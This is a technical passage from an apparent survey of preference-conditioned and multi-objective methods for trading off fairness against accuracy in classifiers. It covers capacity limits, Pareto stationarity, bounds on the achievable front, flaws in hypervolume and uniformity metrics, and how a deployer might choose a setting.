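A model that has trained too little can look like one that is too narrow. In *The Free-Recipe Limit* (2026), researchers trained a language model on pairs of skills together and varied the rank of its trainable add-on, which limits how much it can learn, from 4 to 128. Whether joint training helped or hurt depended on the rank, as expected if capacity were the limit. But in a linear model with no capacity limit, splitting a fixed training budget between two skills could also make joint training look harmful, so the researchers did not attribute the effect to capacity.

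The same ambiguity affects preference-conditioned models, which often train for about as many steps as an ordinary model but divide them among all the preferences. A developer who finds a shortfall should first train the same network for longer, then try a wider one if that doesn't help.

Sharing can also damage the features in the early layers. In the model of early training described above, each step multiplies a feature's strength by a weighted average of two factors, one for each objective. Celik and colleagues require the factors to have the same sign. Suppose instead that a feature's factor is 1.5 for accuracy and −0.5 for fairness. At a preference of (0.25, 0.75), the average is 0.25 × 1.5 − 0.75 × 0.5 = 0, and one step erases the feature for every preference, including those for which it is useful. An exact zero is unlikely, but preferences close to this one would still weaken the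 feature severely.

So far, there is little experimental evidence that sharing hurts performance. YOTO matched or beat the separately trained models in 10 of the 12 comparisons described above. When Celik and colleagues increased the shared part of the FairFace network from 5 to 8 of its 11 blocks, the hypervolume for test errors and gaps went from 0.562 to 0.587, a difference well within the usual variation between runs. Sharing can even help when objectives conflict only weakly. On images that each contain two handwritten digits, separate networks identified the two digits with 91.4% and 88.9% accuracy, while a single setting of MOSEL-LS reached 91.9% and 90.1%. Fairness and accuracy conflict more strongly, so this gain may not carry over.

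### What a capacity shortage does to weighted sums

A shortage of capacity makes individual models worse, and it can also put some of the best compromises out of reach of any weighted sum of the losses. Hu and colleagues prove this for linear multi-task networks, which predict several labels from the same input. A shared linear layer reduces each input to q numbers, and a separate linear output layer, or head, predicts each of the k labels from those numbers. The losses are squared errors. If q is at least k, every label can reach its lowest possible loss at once, so the front is a single point and any choice of weights leads to it. If q is smaller than k, using the shared numbers to predict one label better can make the predictions of another worse.

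Take three labels and a shared layer that produces only one number. Suppose the best linear predictions of the labels have equal variance, and each pair of them has a correlation of −0.2. How well the network predicts a label depends on the squared correlation between the shared number and the best prediction of that label. Four of the possible networks capture these shares of the predictable variance:

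| Network | Label 1 | Label 2 | Label 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favours label 1 | 80% | 20% | 20% |
| Favours label 2 | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| Favours label 3 | 20% | 20% | 80% |
| Balanced | 36% | 36% | 36% |

The balanced network is Pareto optimal, because no other network does at least as well on all three labels and better on one. But it never has the highest weighted average, whatever the weights. The first three networks average 40% on each label, so for any weights at least one of them has a weighted average of 40% or more, compared with 36% for the balanced network.

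The squares cause the problem. A head can reverse the sign of the shared number, so a correlation of −0.6 is as useful as one of 0.6. Each pattern of signs gives its own surface of achievable losses, and with k labels and one shared number there are 2^(k−1) surfaces. Weights can select a point on a smooth surface only if they are perpendicular to the surface there. The balanced network is at a point where three surfaces meet at different tilts, so no weights can be perpendicular to all three. Hu and colleagues call this gradient disagreement.

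With one shared number, weighted sums recover the whole front if one can reverse the signs of some labels so that no two of the best predictions are negatively correlated. That is impossible in the example, because reversing one label fixes two pairs but leaves the third negative. The condition is also necessary under some assumptions about the shape of the front, which Hu and colleagues drop for three labels. They prove a similar result for k − 1 shared numbers, where k is the number of labels, but leave open the cases between one and k − 1. If the best predictions point in random directions, the probability of meeting the condition falls very quickly as the number of labels grows.

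They confirmed the effect on three of the seven outputs in SARCOS, the robot-arm dataset. They fitted 100,000 networks with one shared number, each using a different random weighting of the three outputs. The results clustered at the corners and along parts of the edges of the front, where one or two outputs do well at the expense of the rest. Multiple-gradient descent found balanced solutions in the middle that none of the weightings had reached.

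This result doesn't transfer directly to a fairness classifier. Each label in the theorem has its own head, whereas error and the fairness gap both depend on the same score, and the gap isn't a prediction error for any label. A wide enough linear network removes all conflict between labels, but no width removes the conflict between error and parity in the lending example. Even in the setting of Hu and colleagues, the problem arises only with three or more labels, and the usual fairness front has two objectives. With two labels, reversing a sign can always make the correlation non-negative, so weighted sums recover the whole front.

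Hu and colleagues propose choosing between networks at random, the same remedy as the lender's lotteries. In the example, drawing one of the first three networks with equal probability gives an expected 40% on every label, which dominates the balanced network.

### Pareto stationary points

Even with enough capacity, training may stop in the wrong place. Gradient methods look for Pareto stationary points, where some weights r₁ and r₂, non-negative and summing to one, satisfy

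r₁∇L + r₂∇G = 0.

Celik and colleagues note that this condition is necessary for a model to be locally Pareto optimal, but sufficient only if the losses are convex. A neural network's losses aren't convex in its weights.

At the fair end of the front, Pareto stationarity can be an almost meaningless condition. Suppose G is the squared difference between the groups' average scores. G can't go below zero, so its gradient is zero wherever the averages are equal. A network that gives every applicant a score of 0.1 is therefore Pareto stationary, with r₂ = 1. This network refuses everyone and has an error rate of 53.5%, whereas the parity rule also closes the gap but has an error rate of 30.5%.

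COSMOS, as described above, can stop at a point that isn't even Pareto stationary. In an appendix, Celik and colleagues work out when this happens for a preference that puts nearly all its weight on one objective, with loss ℓᵢ. If the objectives conflict, COSMOS can't stop at a Pareto stationary point when

κ > |ℓ|² / (|ℓ| − ℓᵢ),

where κ is the strength of its cosine term and |ℓ| is the length of the loss vector. With an error loss of 0.10, a gap of 0.30 and the weight on error, the limit is about 0.46. At losses of 0.02 and 0.05, it's below 0.09. Overfitting could therefore turn a harmless κ into a harmful one, by driving the training losses towards zero. Celik and colleagues used κ = 0.1 on FairFace, so this is a possible explanation for COSMOS's collapse there, though an untested one.

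### When the average gradient hides the problem

A conditioned model adds another difficulty, because its weights are trained on many preferences at once. The gradients for different preferences can cancel even though none of them is zero. Navon and colleagues note that their weighted-sum hypernetwork has zero gradient if every classifier it generates is optimal for its preference, but that a zero gradient doesn't imply that the classifiers are optimal. They add that suboptimal points with zero gradient can even be local minima, but that their hypernetworks avoided them in practice.

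Two preferences are enough to see how this happens. Consider again a classifier with a single weight θ and the losses θ² and (θ − 1)². Any θ below 0 or above 1 is dominated, and the best weight for a preference (r₁, r₂) is r₂. Suppose the hypernetwork generates θ = φ + r₂ − r₁, where φ is its only trainable parameter, and training alternates between two preferences. At φ = 0.5 the results are:

| Preference | Best θ | Generated θ | Gradient of the weighted sum |
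|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | 0.1 | −0.3 | −0.8 |
| (0.1, 0.9) | 0.9 | 1.3 | +0.8 |

Training stops because the gradients average to zero, even though each preference's own gradient is far from zero. Both classifiers are dominated. For the first preference, the losses are 0.09 and 1.69, while θ = 0 would give 0 and 1. Neither classifier is Pareto stationary, because for each one a small change in θ would lower both losses.

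A better optimiser wouldn't help, because φ = 0.5 already minimises the average loss. The hypernetwork changes the weight too much when the preference changes, and it has no trainable parameter to scale that change. With a second trainable parameter s and θ = φ + s(r₂ − r₁), φ = 0.5 and s = 0.5 give the best weight for every preference. In a model that already has enough parameters, cancelling gradients would instead mean that training had reached a poor stationary point, which a new starting point or a different algorithm might avoid.

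### The scope of MOSEL's guarantee

Celik and colleagues describe MOSEL as the first method for deep networks at scale to learn a front of Pareto stationary solutions. Their theorem assumes that the early layers θ and the later layers φ each minimise the combined loss for every preference that can be drawn from the Dirichlet distribution. The gradients for θ and φ are then both zero at each preference. Each gradient is a weighted sum of the two losses' gradients, with the same positive weights for θ and φ, so dividing by the total weight gives the condition for Pareto stationarity.

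The algorithm doesn't ensure that this assumption holds. Each step uses only the preference drawn for that batch, so over many steps training follows the gradient of the average loss. It can settle wherever the average gradient is zero, and the example above shows that every classifier at such a point may be dominated.

Treating training as a Stackelberg game doesn't close this gap. Celik and colleagues cite a result that training with a slower leader and a faster follower converges to a local equilibrium of the game if it starts nearby. But in MOSEL the leader and follower minimise the same loss, so any equilibrium is also a point where the ordinary gradient of the average loss is zero. Different learning rates may change which of these points training reaches, but they don't make the gradient zero at each preference. The proofs in the appendices don't supply the missing step either, since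 they concern COSMOS and the growth of shared features early in training.

The theorem's assumption is still plausible for some networks. If the early layers preserve all the information needed for any preference, the later layers can do all the adjusting, and one θ can be best for every preference. For the lender, the early layers would only need to pass on each applicant's group and probability of repaying, because the later layers could then apply the right thresholds. The assumption fails if the early layers have to discard information needed for some preferences.

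The experiments suggest that the trained model often fails to minimise the weighted sum for a given preference. If each classifier minimised its own weighted sum with positive weights, none could dominate another. But on average, only 15.6 of MOSEL-LS's 25 classifiers on COMPAS were non-dominated in the surrogate losses, compared with 22.8 on Adult. Sampling error could explain some of the dominated classifiers if Celik and colleagues calculated these losses on test data. A more direct check would be to compute the trained model's two loss gradients on the training data at each preference and find their shortest weighted average. If the length of that average is clearly above zero, the classifier for that preference isn't Pareto stationary.

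## How can the shortfall be measured?

The true front is unknown on real data, so researchers can't measure a model's distance from it directly. Instead, they bound the front from both sides. Any trained model provides one bound, because its own trade-off is achievable. The other bound requires an argument that nothing much better exists, based on either an assumption about the model or a theory that covers every classifier.

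### An upper bound from any trained model

Taufiq and colleagues calculate an interval for the smallest fairness gap that a class of models can achieve at a given accuracy. They measure a trained model's accuracy and gap on calibration data, which are labelled cases not used in training. From these measurements they calculate a lower limit L on the model's real accuracy and an upper limit U on its real gap. Each limit holds with probability 97.5%, so both hold with probability at least 95%. When both hold, the smallest achievable gap at accuracy L can't exceed U, because the model itself has a gap of at most U and an accuracy of at least L. The bound is valid even if the model is badly trained, but it is looser.

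How loose the limits are depends on the number of calibration cases. Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any average of independent values between 0 and 1, gives a margin of

δ = √( ln(2/α) / 2n )

for n cases and a confidence level of 1 − α. With 5,000 cases and 95% confidence, the margin is √(3.69/10,000) = 0.019. A classifier that is right for 84% of these cases therefore has a real accuracy between 82.1% and 85.9%.

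The gap is harder to measure precisely, because each group's rate comes only from that group's cases. If 500 of the 5,000 people belong to the smaller group, the margin on its acceptance rate is 0.061. An upper limit on the gap has to allow for errors in both groups' rates. Splitting the permitted 2.5% chance of failure equally between them gives margins of 0.066 and 0.022, or 0.088 in total. Measuring a parity gap of 0.06 for a model then proves only that a gap of 0.148 is achievable. The margin is wider for equal opportunity. If 50 of the 500 people deserve a positive decision, the margin on the group's true positive rate is 0.19. Halving any of these margins takes four times as many cases.

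Taufiq and colleagues also try pairing each person in the smaller group with a random person from the larger one and averaging the differences. With Hoeffding's inequality, this narrows the margin on the gap only when the groups are similar in size. For two groups of 2,500, the margin falls from 0.059 to 0.054, but for groups of 500 and 4,500 it rises from 0.088 to 0.121 because 4,000 people go unused. Methods that take the variance into account give smaller margins. For an acceptance rate of 10% in a group of 500, the normal approximation gives a margin of 0.026, compared with 0.061 from Hoeffding's inequality, but it is reliable only in large samples.

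The intervals' 95% guarantee applies to one setting of the model at a time, not to the whole front at once.

### A lower bound and the unknown Δ

Measuring the model is not enough to establish a lower bound on the smallest achievable gap, because other models in the class might have much smaller gaps. Let the model's shortfall, Δ, be its real gap minus the smallest gap that any model in the class can achieve at the same accuracy. If the model's gap is at least L′ and its accuracy is at most U′, the smallest achievable gap at accuracy U′ is at least L′ − Δ, but Δ depends on models that nobody has trained.

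To estimate Δ, Taufiq and colleagues train two ordinary models, each with a randomly chosen weight on the gap, and compare them with the curve of their YOTO model. Suppose YOTO has a gap of 0.12 at 82% accuracy and one of the ordinary models has a gap of 0.09 at the same accuracy. If this is the larger of the two differences, they set Δ to 0.03 and lower the entire lower bound by that amount. If neither ordinary model has a smaller gap than YOTO at the same accuracy, they set Δ to zero.

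This estimate can be far too small because the ordinary models minimise the same surrogate loss as YOTO and are therefore likely to share its weaknesses. If the best network in the class could reach a gap of 0.05 but all three trained models stop at 0.12, the estimated Δ is zero while the true Δ is 0.07. The "lower bound" may then exclude gaps that a better training method would achieve.

On Adult, 54% of the separately trained models lay below the uncorrected lower bound for equalized odds, and none lay below it after the correction. The results for equalized odds on COMPAS are less reassuring. Taufiq and colleagues write that YOTO beat the separate models there and needed no correction, yet in their table for one kind of interval, 80% of the separate models lie below the lower bound, whether with zero, two or five extra models. Either the table contains a mistake or the correction failed.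 With another kind of interval, the share is 10%.

### How existing methods compare with the intervals

Taufiq and colleagues checked seven other methods of training or adjusting classifiers against their intervals, using four datasets and three fairness criteria. They call a point suboptimal if it lies above the interval, meaning its fairness gap is too large for its accuracy. One of the seven was the reductions approach, which turns a limit on the gap into a series of ordinary classification problems that penalize some mistakes more than others.

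| Method | Share suboptimal, main table | Share suboptimal, average of the detailed tables | Share suboptimal after allowing for the method's own sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| Randomised thresholds | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Penalty on transformed scores | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.25 |
| Reductions | 0.21 | 0.55 | 0.18 |
| Penalty on raw scores | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
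| Penalty on smoothed rates | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Separate models with YOTO's loss | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| YOTO | 0.00 | not given | not given |

YOTO's perfect score is almost automatic, because the intervals surround its own measured accuracy and gap. For every other method, "suboptimal" means clearly worse than YOTO. The table is good evidence that some methods fall short, because YOTO achieves a better trade-off. It is much weaker evidence that YOTO is near the best possible front. Few points from the other methods beat YOTO by falling below the intervals (3% for adversarial training and at most 1% for the rest), but a better trade-off than YOTO's may still be possible.

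The exact shares are also uncertain. The second column of figures averages the results that the appendix gives for each dataset and criterion, and for several methods this average is well above the figure in the main table. The gap is largest for Reductions, which the detailed tables cover only on Adult and COMPAS, where its share ranges from 0.17 to 0.90. The last column counts a point as suboptimal only if it stays above the interval after the most favourable correction for its own sampling error. Taufiq and colleagues describe these results as similar to the main ones, but the share for adversarial training falls by more than half.

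### A limit for all classifiers

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination*, avoid the unknown Δ by estimating the highest accuracy any classifier could reach under a given fairness constraint. This maximum captures what they call "aleatoric" discrimination, which comes from the data distribution. The shortfall is what they call "epistemic" discrimination, which is how far a real classifier falls below the maximum.

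Accuracy and the common fairness gaps depend only on a small table, which gives the probability of each decision for each combination of group and true outcome. So we can search over tables instead of classifiers, which are too numerous to check one by one. With two groups, two outcomes and two decisions, the table has eight numbers. The hard part is knowing which tables a classifier can produce. In the lending example, no lender can avoid all mistakes, with true positive rates of 100% and false positive rates of zero, because some applicants with the same probability of repaying repay and others don't.

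Wang and colleagues use a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell to describe the achievable tables with an infinite list of inequalities. Their algorithm uses only the ones it needs:

1. Find the most accurate table that meets the fairness limit and every inequality collected so far.
2. Search for the inequality that this table violates most.
3. Add that inequality to the collection and repeat.

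Each inequality removes only unachievable tables, so apart from estimation error the estimated limit never drops below the real one. In the first round, before any inequalities were added, the estimated limit was close to 100% accuracy whatever the permitted gap. After up to 20 rounds on Adult and COMPAS, it fell almost to the accuracy of two existing methods, reductions and FairProjection, which adjusts a trained classifier's probabilities. The real limit must lie between the estimated limit and the accuracy of these methods, so their shortfall was small.

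However, the experiment leaves out overfitting, because Wang and colleagues trained and tested the methods on the same full dataset, treating it as the entire population. A bank would also need good estimates of how likely each person is to belong to each combination of group and outcome. If these estimates miss real differences between people, the calculated limit will be too low and the shortfall will look too small.

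The constraints on which tables are possible also explain why, in the previous section, no method came near a theoretical front for Adult. Wang and colleagues point out that the earlier technique used to compute that front allowed many tables that no classifier can produce. The distance from that front is therefore a poor measure of the real shortfall.

On Adult with equalized odds, Taufiq and colleagues judge 90% of the reductions approach's points suboptimal, while Wang and colleagues find the approach close to the limit for all classifiers. Wang and colleagues started from a classifier whose accuracy was close to the best possible and did not use separate test data. The large shortfall that Taufiq and colleagues found therefore more likely comes from overfitting or a weaker underlying classifier than from the reductions approach itself.

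Missing data can also lower the limit. Wang and colleagues erased 10%, 50% or 70% of the entries for women in Adult and for Black defendants in COMPAS, but always 10% for the other group, and filled the blanks with the most common value. As they erased more entries, the estimated limit fell along with the accuracy of reductions, so a developer whose data has many such gaps needs better records more than a better algorithm.

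### The shortfall that limited data makes unavoidable

With a finite training set, even the best possible method usually misses the front. In the October 2026 revision of their paper, Fallah and colleagues calculate how far it misses for linear regression, which predicts a number rather than a yes-or-no decision. Groups A and B share one predictor, and the fairness gap is the difference between their average squared errors. The user puts a weight w on A's error and 1 − w on B's. The shortfall is how much the fitted predictor's weighted error exceeds the lowest possible weighted error.

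In the simplest case, the features vary in the same way in both groups and the developer knows how. The expected shortfall of the best method is then approximately

d × [ w²σ_A²/n_A + (1 − w)²σ_B²/n_B ],

where d is the number of features, n_A and n_B are the numbers of training cases, and σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the part of the outcome that the features can't predict. No other method has a smaller expected shortfall in the worst case. With 20 features, variances of 1 and equal weights, 2,500 cases from each group give a shortfall of 0.004. With 4,500 from A and 500 from B it is 0.011, nearly three times as large, although the total is the same. The formula also tells a developer how to spend a fixed budget for data: collect cases in proportion to wσ_A and (1 − w)σ_B. If the developer has to estimate how the features vary as well, there is an additional error that grows with the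 difference between the groups' best predictors. For very different groups, it pays to sample more evenly.

A small shortfall in the weighted error can come with a large change in fairness. Suppose there is one feature with variance 1 in both groups, and the best coefficient is 1 for group A and 0 for group B. With equal weights, the best shared coefficient is 0.5, and if the noise is equal, both groups have the same error. If the coefficient estimated from the data is 0.52 instead, the average error rises by only 0.0004. But A's error falls by 0.0196 and B's rises by 0.0204, which opens a gap of 0.04, a hundred times the increase in average error. Fallah and colleagues show that, in general, a small estimation error changes the weighted total only to second order but can shift error from one group to the other to first order.

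They also prove a bound that covers every weight at once, unlike the YOTO intervals. This bound on the distance between the intended and achieved pairs of group errors shrinks with the square root of the group sample sizes, so four times as much data from both groups halves it. They extend the analysis to logistic regression and find the same kinds of error, but there they don't prove that no method can do better. These results don't give the shortfall of a particular neural network.

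### How hypervolume can mislead

Most experiments don't estimate the shortfall at all and compare methods by hypervolume. The ranking can depend on the reference point. Take one method that offers a single good compromise and another that offers only two extremes:

| Settings offered (error, gap) | Hypervolume, reference (0.35, 0.35) | Hypervolume, reference (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| (0.20, 0.10) | 0.038 | 0.720 |
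| (0.15, 0.30) and (0.30, 0.02) | 0.024 | 0.791 |

Moving the reference point further away shifts the advantage from the compromise to the extremes. Sakata and Fukuchi place theirs just beyond the worst values among the non-dominated points of all the methods they compare, so adding one method with an unusual setting can move the reference point for the others. When they varied the distance, the ranking of methods stayed the same on CelebA and Adult and changed only slightly on UTKFace and COMPAS.

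Dominated points also have no effect on hypervolume. The three lending rules have a hypervolume of 0.046 with the reference point at (0.40, 0.40). Suppose a conditioned model reaches these rules at three of its ten settings, and the other seven all give an error rate of 39% and a gap of 0.35. Its hypervolume is still 0.046, although most of its settings give users a bad classifier. Inverted hypervolume does increase when bad settings are added. With the best corner of the graph at an error rate of 25% and no gap, it is 0.0065 for the three good rules and 0.049 with the seven bad settings included. But a single bad setting would raise it just as much, so a user also needs to know how many settings are dominated.

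Deleting dominated points after testing also favors points that scored well by chance. If 25 independent classifiers each have a true error rate of 15% and are tested on 5,000 cases, the one with the best score will look about one percentage point more accurate than it is. The settings of a single conditioned model tend to make similar mistakes, so chance inflates their results less than those of separately trained models.

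### Why studies disagree about YOTO

YOTO looks close to optimal in the experiments of Taufiq and colleagues, but Sakata and Fukuchi found that it had the lowest hypervolume of five methods on all four of their datasets. The rankings barely depended on the choice of reference point, so that choice doesn't explain YOTO's low ranking.

This is partly because hypervolume makes YOTO look worse than inverted hypervolume does. By inverted hypervolume, YOTO came last only on COMPAS, and it tied with FairBayes on UTKFace. On CelebA, the quartiles that Sakata and Fukuchi report imply that YOTO beat even GFB in at least three of the five runs, but one very poor run made its average worse. A low hypervolume with few bad settings suggests that YOTO's fronts were often too short, rather than poor throughout.

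Sakata and Fukuchi may also have undertrained YOTO. They report training times for 100 passes through the data, while Taufiq and colleagues allowed up to 1,000 on everything except text. Taufiq and colleagues also show that a YOTO model stopped after 20 passes on COMPAS falls clearly above their interval. Sakata and Fukuchi's model selection also favoured the threshold methods, FairBayes and GFB. They chose the versions of these with the highest hypervolume on validation data, but chose YOTO by its validation loss because calculating its hypervolume after every pass would have taken too long. They note that YOTO may need a network about twice as wide as an ordinary one, yet they describe adding only the layers that respond to the preference.

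Both studies drew the weight on the gap from the same distribution, spread evenly over the powers of ten from 0.000001 to 10. About 71% of the draws are below 0.1, and all of these would lead to the unconstrained rule if the lender could train on actual error and gap. The middle rule is best for weights between 0.1 and 0.2, which make up only 4% of the draws.

The first study has a different weakness. On Adult and COMPAS, its YOTO model is a logistic regression in which the preference only rescales and shifts the final score. As long as the scale is positive, this never changes how people are ranked, so changing the preference has the same effect on decisions as moving a single cut-off for everybody. The model can't, for example, rely less on marital status when the user asks for more fairness. Taufiq and colleagues also tested their intervals on synthetic data with a known front, and the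 intervals contained it. But the test could not reveal this limitation, because each person had only one feature and the researchers calculated the front from single cut-offs on it.

The studies also used different tasks. On CelebA, one predicted smiling and the other attractiveness. On COMPAS, one compared Black defendants with everyone else, and the other white defendants with everyone else. They share only one task, demographic parity between men and women on Adult, where the evidence conflicts less than the headline results suggest. Before the correction for Δ, a quarter of the separately trained models in the first study lay below YOTO's lower bound. In the second, YOTO's hypervolume was well below that of FairBayes.

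## Does a user get the trade-off they asked for?

A learned front can lie close to the true one and still be hard to use, because hypervolume doesn't measure which setting produced which classifier. If a model reached the right points but swapped the settings for its accurate and fair ends, its hypervolume would be the same. To judge whether users get what they ask for, we first have to define which trade-off each setting requests.

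### Three meanings of a preference

A user can specify a trade-off as weights on the losses, a ray in the space of losses, or a limit on the fairness gap. Suppose the lender in the running example wants a balanced outcome, which it defines as halving the parity gap from 0.30 to 0.15. A point on the front achieves this with an error rate of 28.0%. The requests below all sound balanced, but only the last one reaches that point.

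| What the lender enters | Error | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights on error and gap | 30.5% | 0 |
| Equal weights on error and squared gap | 28.5% | 0.10 |
| The ray on which error and gap are equal | 26.8% | 0.27 |
| A limit of 0.15 on the gap | 28.0% | 0.15 |

Equal weights fail because the front's slope never exceeds 0.2, so the weighted sum keeps falling until the gap reaches zero. If the gap g is squared, the slope of g² is 2g, which drops below the front's slope of 0.2 once g is under 0.10, so the weighted sum is lowest at a gap of 0.10. Researchers use both absolute and squared differences as fairness losses, and a user who sees only the preference setting can't tell which one the developer chose.

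The meaning of a larger number varies too. In the ray version of Navon and colleagues, a larger number for fairness leads to a smaller fairness loss. Du, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Controllable Pareto Trade-off between Fairness and Accuracy*, use the opposite convention. Their reference vector gives the desired ratio of the fairness loss to the classification loss, so (2, 1) means a fairness loss twice the classification loss, which favours accuracy. A limit on the fairness gap is easier to interpret and check, provided it applies to the actual gap and not to a surrogate.

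### Measuring whether the model follows the ray

For the ray reading, Mahapatra and Rajan proposed a measure called uniformity. With m losses ℓ₁, …, ℓ_m and a preference r, let

sⱼ = rⱼℓⱼ / (r₁ℓ₁ + … + r_mℓ_m),

uniformity = 1 − [s₁ log(m s₁) + … + s_m log(m s_m)].

On the requested ray, all the products rⱼℓⱼ are equal, so each share sⱼ is 1/m and uniformity is 1. If one product makes up the whole total, uniformity falls to 1 − log m, which is about 0.31 for two losses and −0.10 for three.

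Navon and colleagues report uniformity for their three fairness datasets, where the losses are one for classification and two for fairness.

| Uniformity | Adult | Default | Bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models, weighted sum | 0.109 | 0.069 | 0.215 |
| Separate models, cones | 0.458 | 0.471 | 0.497 |
| Separate models, EPO search | 0.734 | 0.533 | 0.881 |
| Hypernetwork, weighted sum | 0.289 | 0.108 | 0.615 |
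| Hypernetwork, ray (EPO search) | 0.701 | 0.359 | 0.821 |

Even 0.701 is a loose match. If the user asked for three equal products, a single classifier would score about that with one product at 71% of the total and the other two at about 14% each. At 0.359, the largest product could make up 88%.

These misses probably have causes besides the hypernetwork. Separate models trained with EPO search reached only 0.533 on Default, even though they were scored on the same rays they were trained for. Some requested points may not exist, as happens in the lending example when the ray passes above the end of the front. On three image tasks, where two similar classification losses compete, the ray-based hypernetwork scored between 0.92 and 0.95, slightly above the separate models. Matching the requested trade-off therefore seems harder when one objective is a fairness loss that can fall almost to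 zero.

A low uniformity score for a weighted-sum method shows that weights don't work as rays, not that training ignored them. The lender's parity rule, for example, is exactly the right answer to a request for equal weights, but its gap is zero, so its uniformity is the lowest possible for two losses. A low score still matters to a user who expects a ray. On Adult, the weighted-sum hypernetwork had the largest hypervolume of all the methods but a uniformity of only 0.289.

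Uniformity also doesn't show which loss is too large. If a user asks for equal products, shares of 25% and 75% score the same in either order, though a user who cares about fairness would much prefer one to the other. *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (2026) criticises a similar measure, the cosine of the angle between preference and result, for the same reason. It proposes using a rank correlation to measure controllability, the degree to which changing a preference changes behaviour in the desired way. For fairness, one could raise the weight on the gap in steps and check how consistently the gap falls. Gaps of 0.30, 0.10, 0.18, 0.05 and 0 at five rising weights have a rank correlation of −0.9 with the weight, where −1 would be perfect. The measure suits a user who adjusts a setting until the result looks right, but it can't detect sudden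 jumps.

### Making text classifiers follow a reference vector

Du and colleagues tried to improve control over the trade-off in text classification. Their method, Controllable Pareto Trade-off (CPT), trains a separate classifier for each reference vector, so it isn't preference-conditioned, but it addresses problems that conditioned models also have.

CPT measures how far the ratio of the two losses is from the reference vector. While the distance is above a small threshold, training lowers only the loss that is too large relative to the other. Once the ratio is close enough, multiple-gradient descent lowers the classification loss, the fairness loss and the distance together.

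Two further changes make the gradients more reliable. CPT replaces each loss's gradient with a moving average over recent batches, because a single batch may lack whole subgroups. In one of the paper's datasets, only 183 of 19,060 training comments were positive examples from the Asian subgroup, so about 29% of random batches of 128 would contain none. CPT also ignores the gradients of weights that are close to zero, on the theory that these gradients mostly add noise to the choice of update direction.

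Du and colleagues tested CPT on toxic comments from Jigsaw, with race as the sensitive attribute, and on biographies from five medical occupations, with gender. On the training data, CPT's losses lay close to all six requested rays. EPO search missed the rays that favoured fairness, and the cone method's models clustered in two regions. The table shows test results on Jigsaw. Its gap sums each racial group's differences from the overall true and false positive rates, so it isn't comparable with the gaps above.

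| Reference vector (fairness loss, classification loss) | Weighted sum: accuracy, gap | EPO search: accuracy, gap | CPT: accuracy, gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 74.8%, 7.40 | 73.9%, 4.92 | 73.2%, 7.86 |
| (3, 2) | 74.4%, 6.70 | 74.4%, 5.30 | 72.5%, 5.28 |
| (1, 1) | 74.4%, 5.86 | 73.6%, 6.69 | 72.1%, 3.47 |
| (2, 3) | 74.2%, 5.13 | 73.7%, 5.08 | 71.4%, 2.81 |
| (1, 2) | 74.1%, 5.14 | 73.4%, 4.84 | 70.8%, 2.58 |
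| (1, 3) | 50.8%, 0.11 | 73.1%, 5.54 | 69.8%, 2.55 |

With CPT, accuracy and the gap both fall at every step, as a user would expect. With EPO search, the gap rises and falls almost at random. The weighted sum orders its models nearly as well as CPT, but its last step goes from a useful classifier to one no better than guessing. CPT is also the only method with models at gaps between 2.5 and 3.5.

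Better control did not always give better classifiers. On Jigsaw, the weighted sum's model at (2, 3) dominated CPT's first two models. On the biographies, the weighted sum's fairest model had 90.6% accuracy and a gap of 7.38, which dominated four of CPT's six models. CPT's hypervolume, calculated from the test losses, was much larger than the weighted sum's on both datasets (0.73 against 0.53, and 0.54 against 0.29), but only 0.01 larger than EPO search's.

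A training setting can also shift the balance a given vector produces. When Du and colleagues raised the moving-average weight for the fairness gradient from 0.80 to 0.88 at the vector (1, 1), the fairness loss fell and the classification loss rose. They warn that these weights are tedious to tune and may not carry over to other datasets.

Control over the whole dataset also doesn't guarantee control within each class. In a small check with ten men and ten women per occupation, moving from (2, 1) to (1, 2) reduced the share of surgeons the classifier recognised from 50% to 10% for men and from 40% to 10% for women. The gap closed because the classifier now missed 90% of both male and female surgeons. For physicians, the same change raised the men's rate from 80% to 90% and left the women's at 100%. A user who looked only at the overall gap would not have seen either effect.

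### Choosing a setting

Because the numbers on the scale are so unreliable, a deployer should choose a setting by its results. The simplest procedure is to run the model at perhaps 25 settings on held-out data, plot error against the actual gap, and discard the dominated settings. The deployer can then apply a rule fixed in advance, such as taking the most accurate setting whose gap is below a limit. Celik and colleagues call choosing a preference vector an open problem and note that it gets harder with more objectives. A plot is enough for two objectives, but it isn't a practical way to inspect a front in seven dimensions.

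Searching many settings makes the chosen one look better than it is. In the earlier example with 5,000 test cases, 500 of them from the smaller group, the margin on a single setting's parity gap was 0.088. For the margins to hold for 25 settings at once, the deployer has to divide the permitted chance of error by 25, which widens each margin to 0.116. A setting chosen for its measured gap of 0.06 could have a real gap as large as 0.176. The deployer can avoid the wider margin by choosing a setting on one dataset and measuring only that setting on another.

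A rule can also stop giving the trade-off the user chose when the population changes. Suppose the lender picks the middle rule, with an error rate of 28.5% and a gap of 0.10. In a downturn, ten of group B's thirty strong applicants drop to its lowest band. The lender now accepts 40% of group B instead of 50%, so the gap doubles to 0.20, while the error rate only rises to 29.0%. A lender who monitored accuracy alone would miss the change. The lender also knows its acceptance rates at once, but to measure accuracy it has to wait to see who repays, and it never finds out for the people it refused.

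### One user's setting and everybody's decisions

A more basic objection to the idea of a user's own trade-off is that a fairness gap is a property of a whole set of decisions, not of a single decision. The gap a developer measures at one setting describes the result of judging everyone at that setting. If a deployer changes the setting from person to person because the stakes differ, as Han and colleagues envisage, none of the measured gaps describes the result.

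The same problem arises between deployers. Suppose two lenders each have perfect demographic parity. The first accepts 60% of its applicants from either group and the second accepts 20%. Of the people in group A, 80% apply to the first lender and 20% to the second. For group B the shares are reversed. The pooled acceptance rates are

group A: 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 52%,

group B: 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 28%.

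Two lenders that each have parity produce a gap of 0.24 when their decisions are pooled. This gap is the difference between the groups in where they apply multiplied by the difference between the lenders' acceptance rates, here 0.6 × 0.4. Pooling can also hide unfairness. If both groups split evenly between two lenders, and one lender favours group A by 20 percentage points while the other favours group B by 20 points, the pooled gap is zero.

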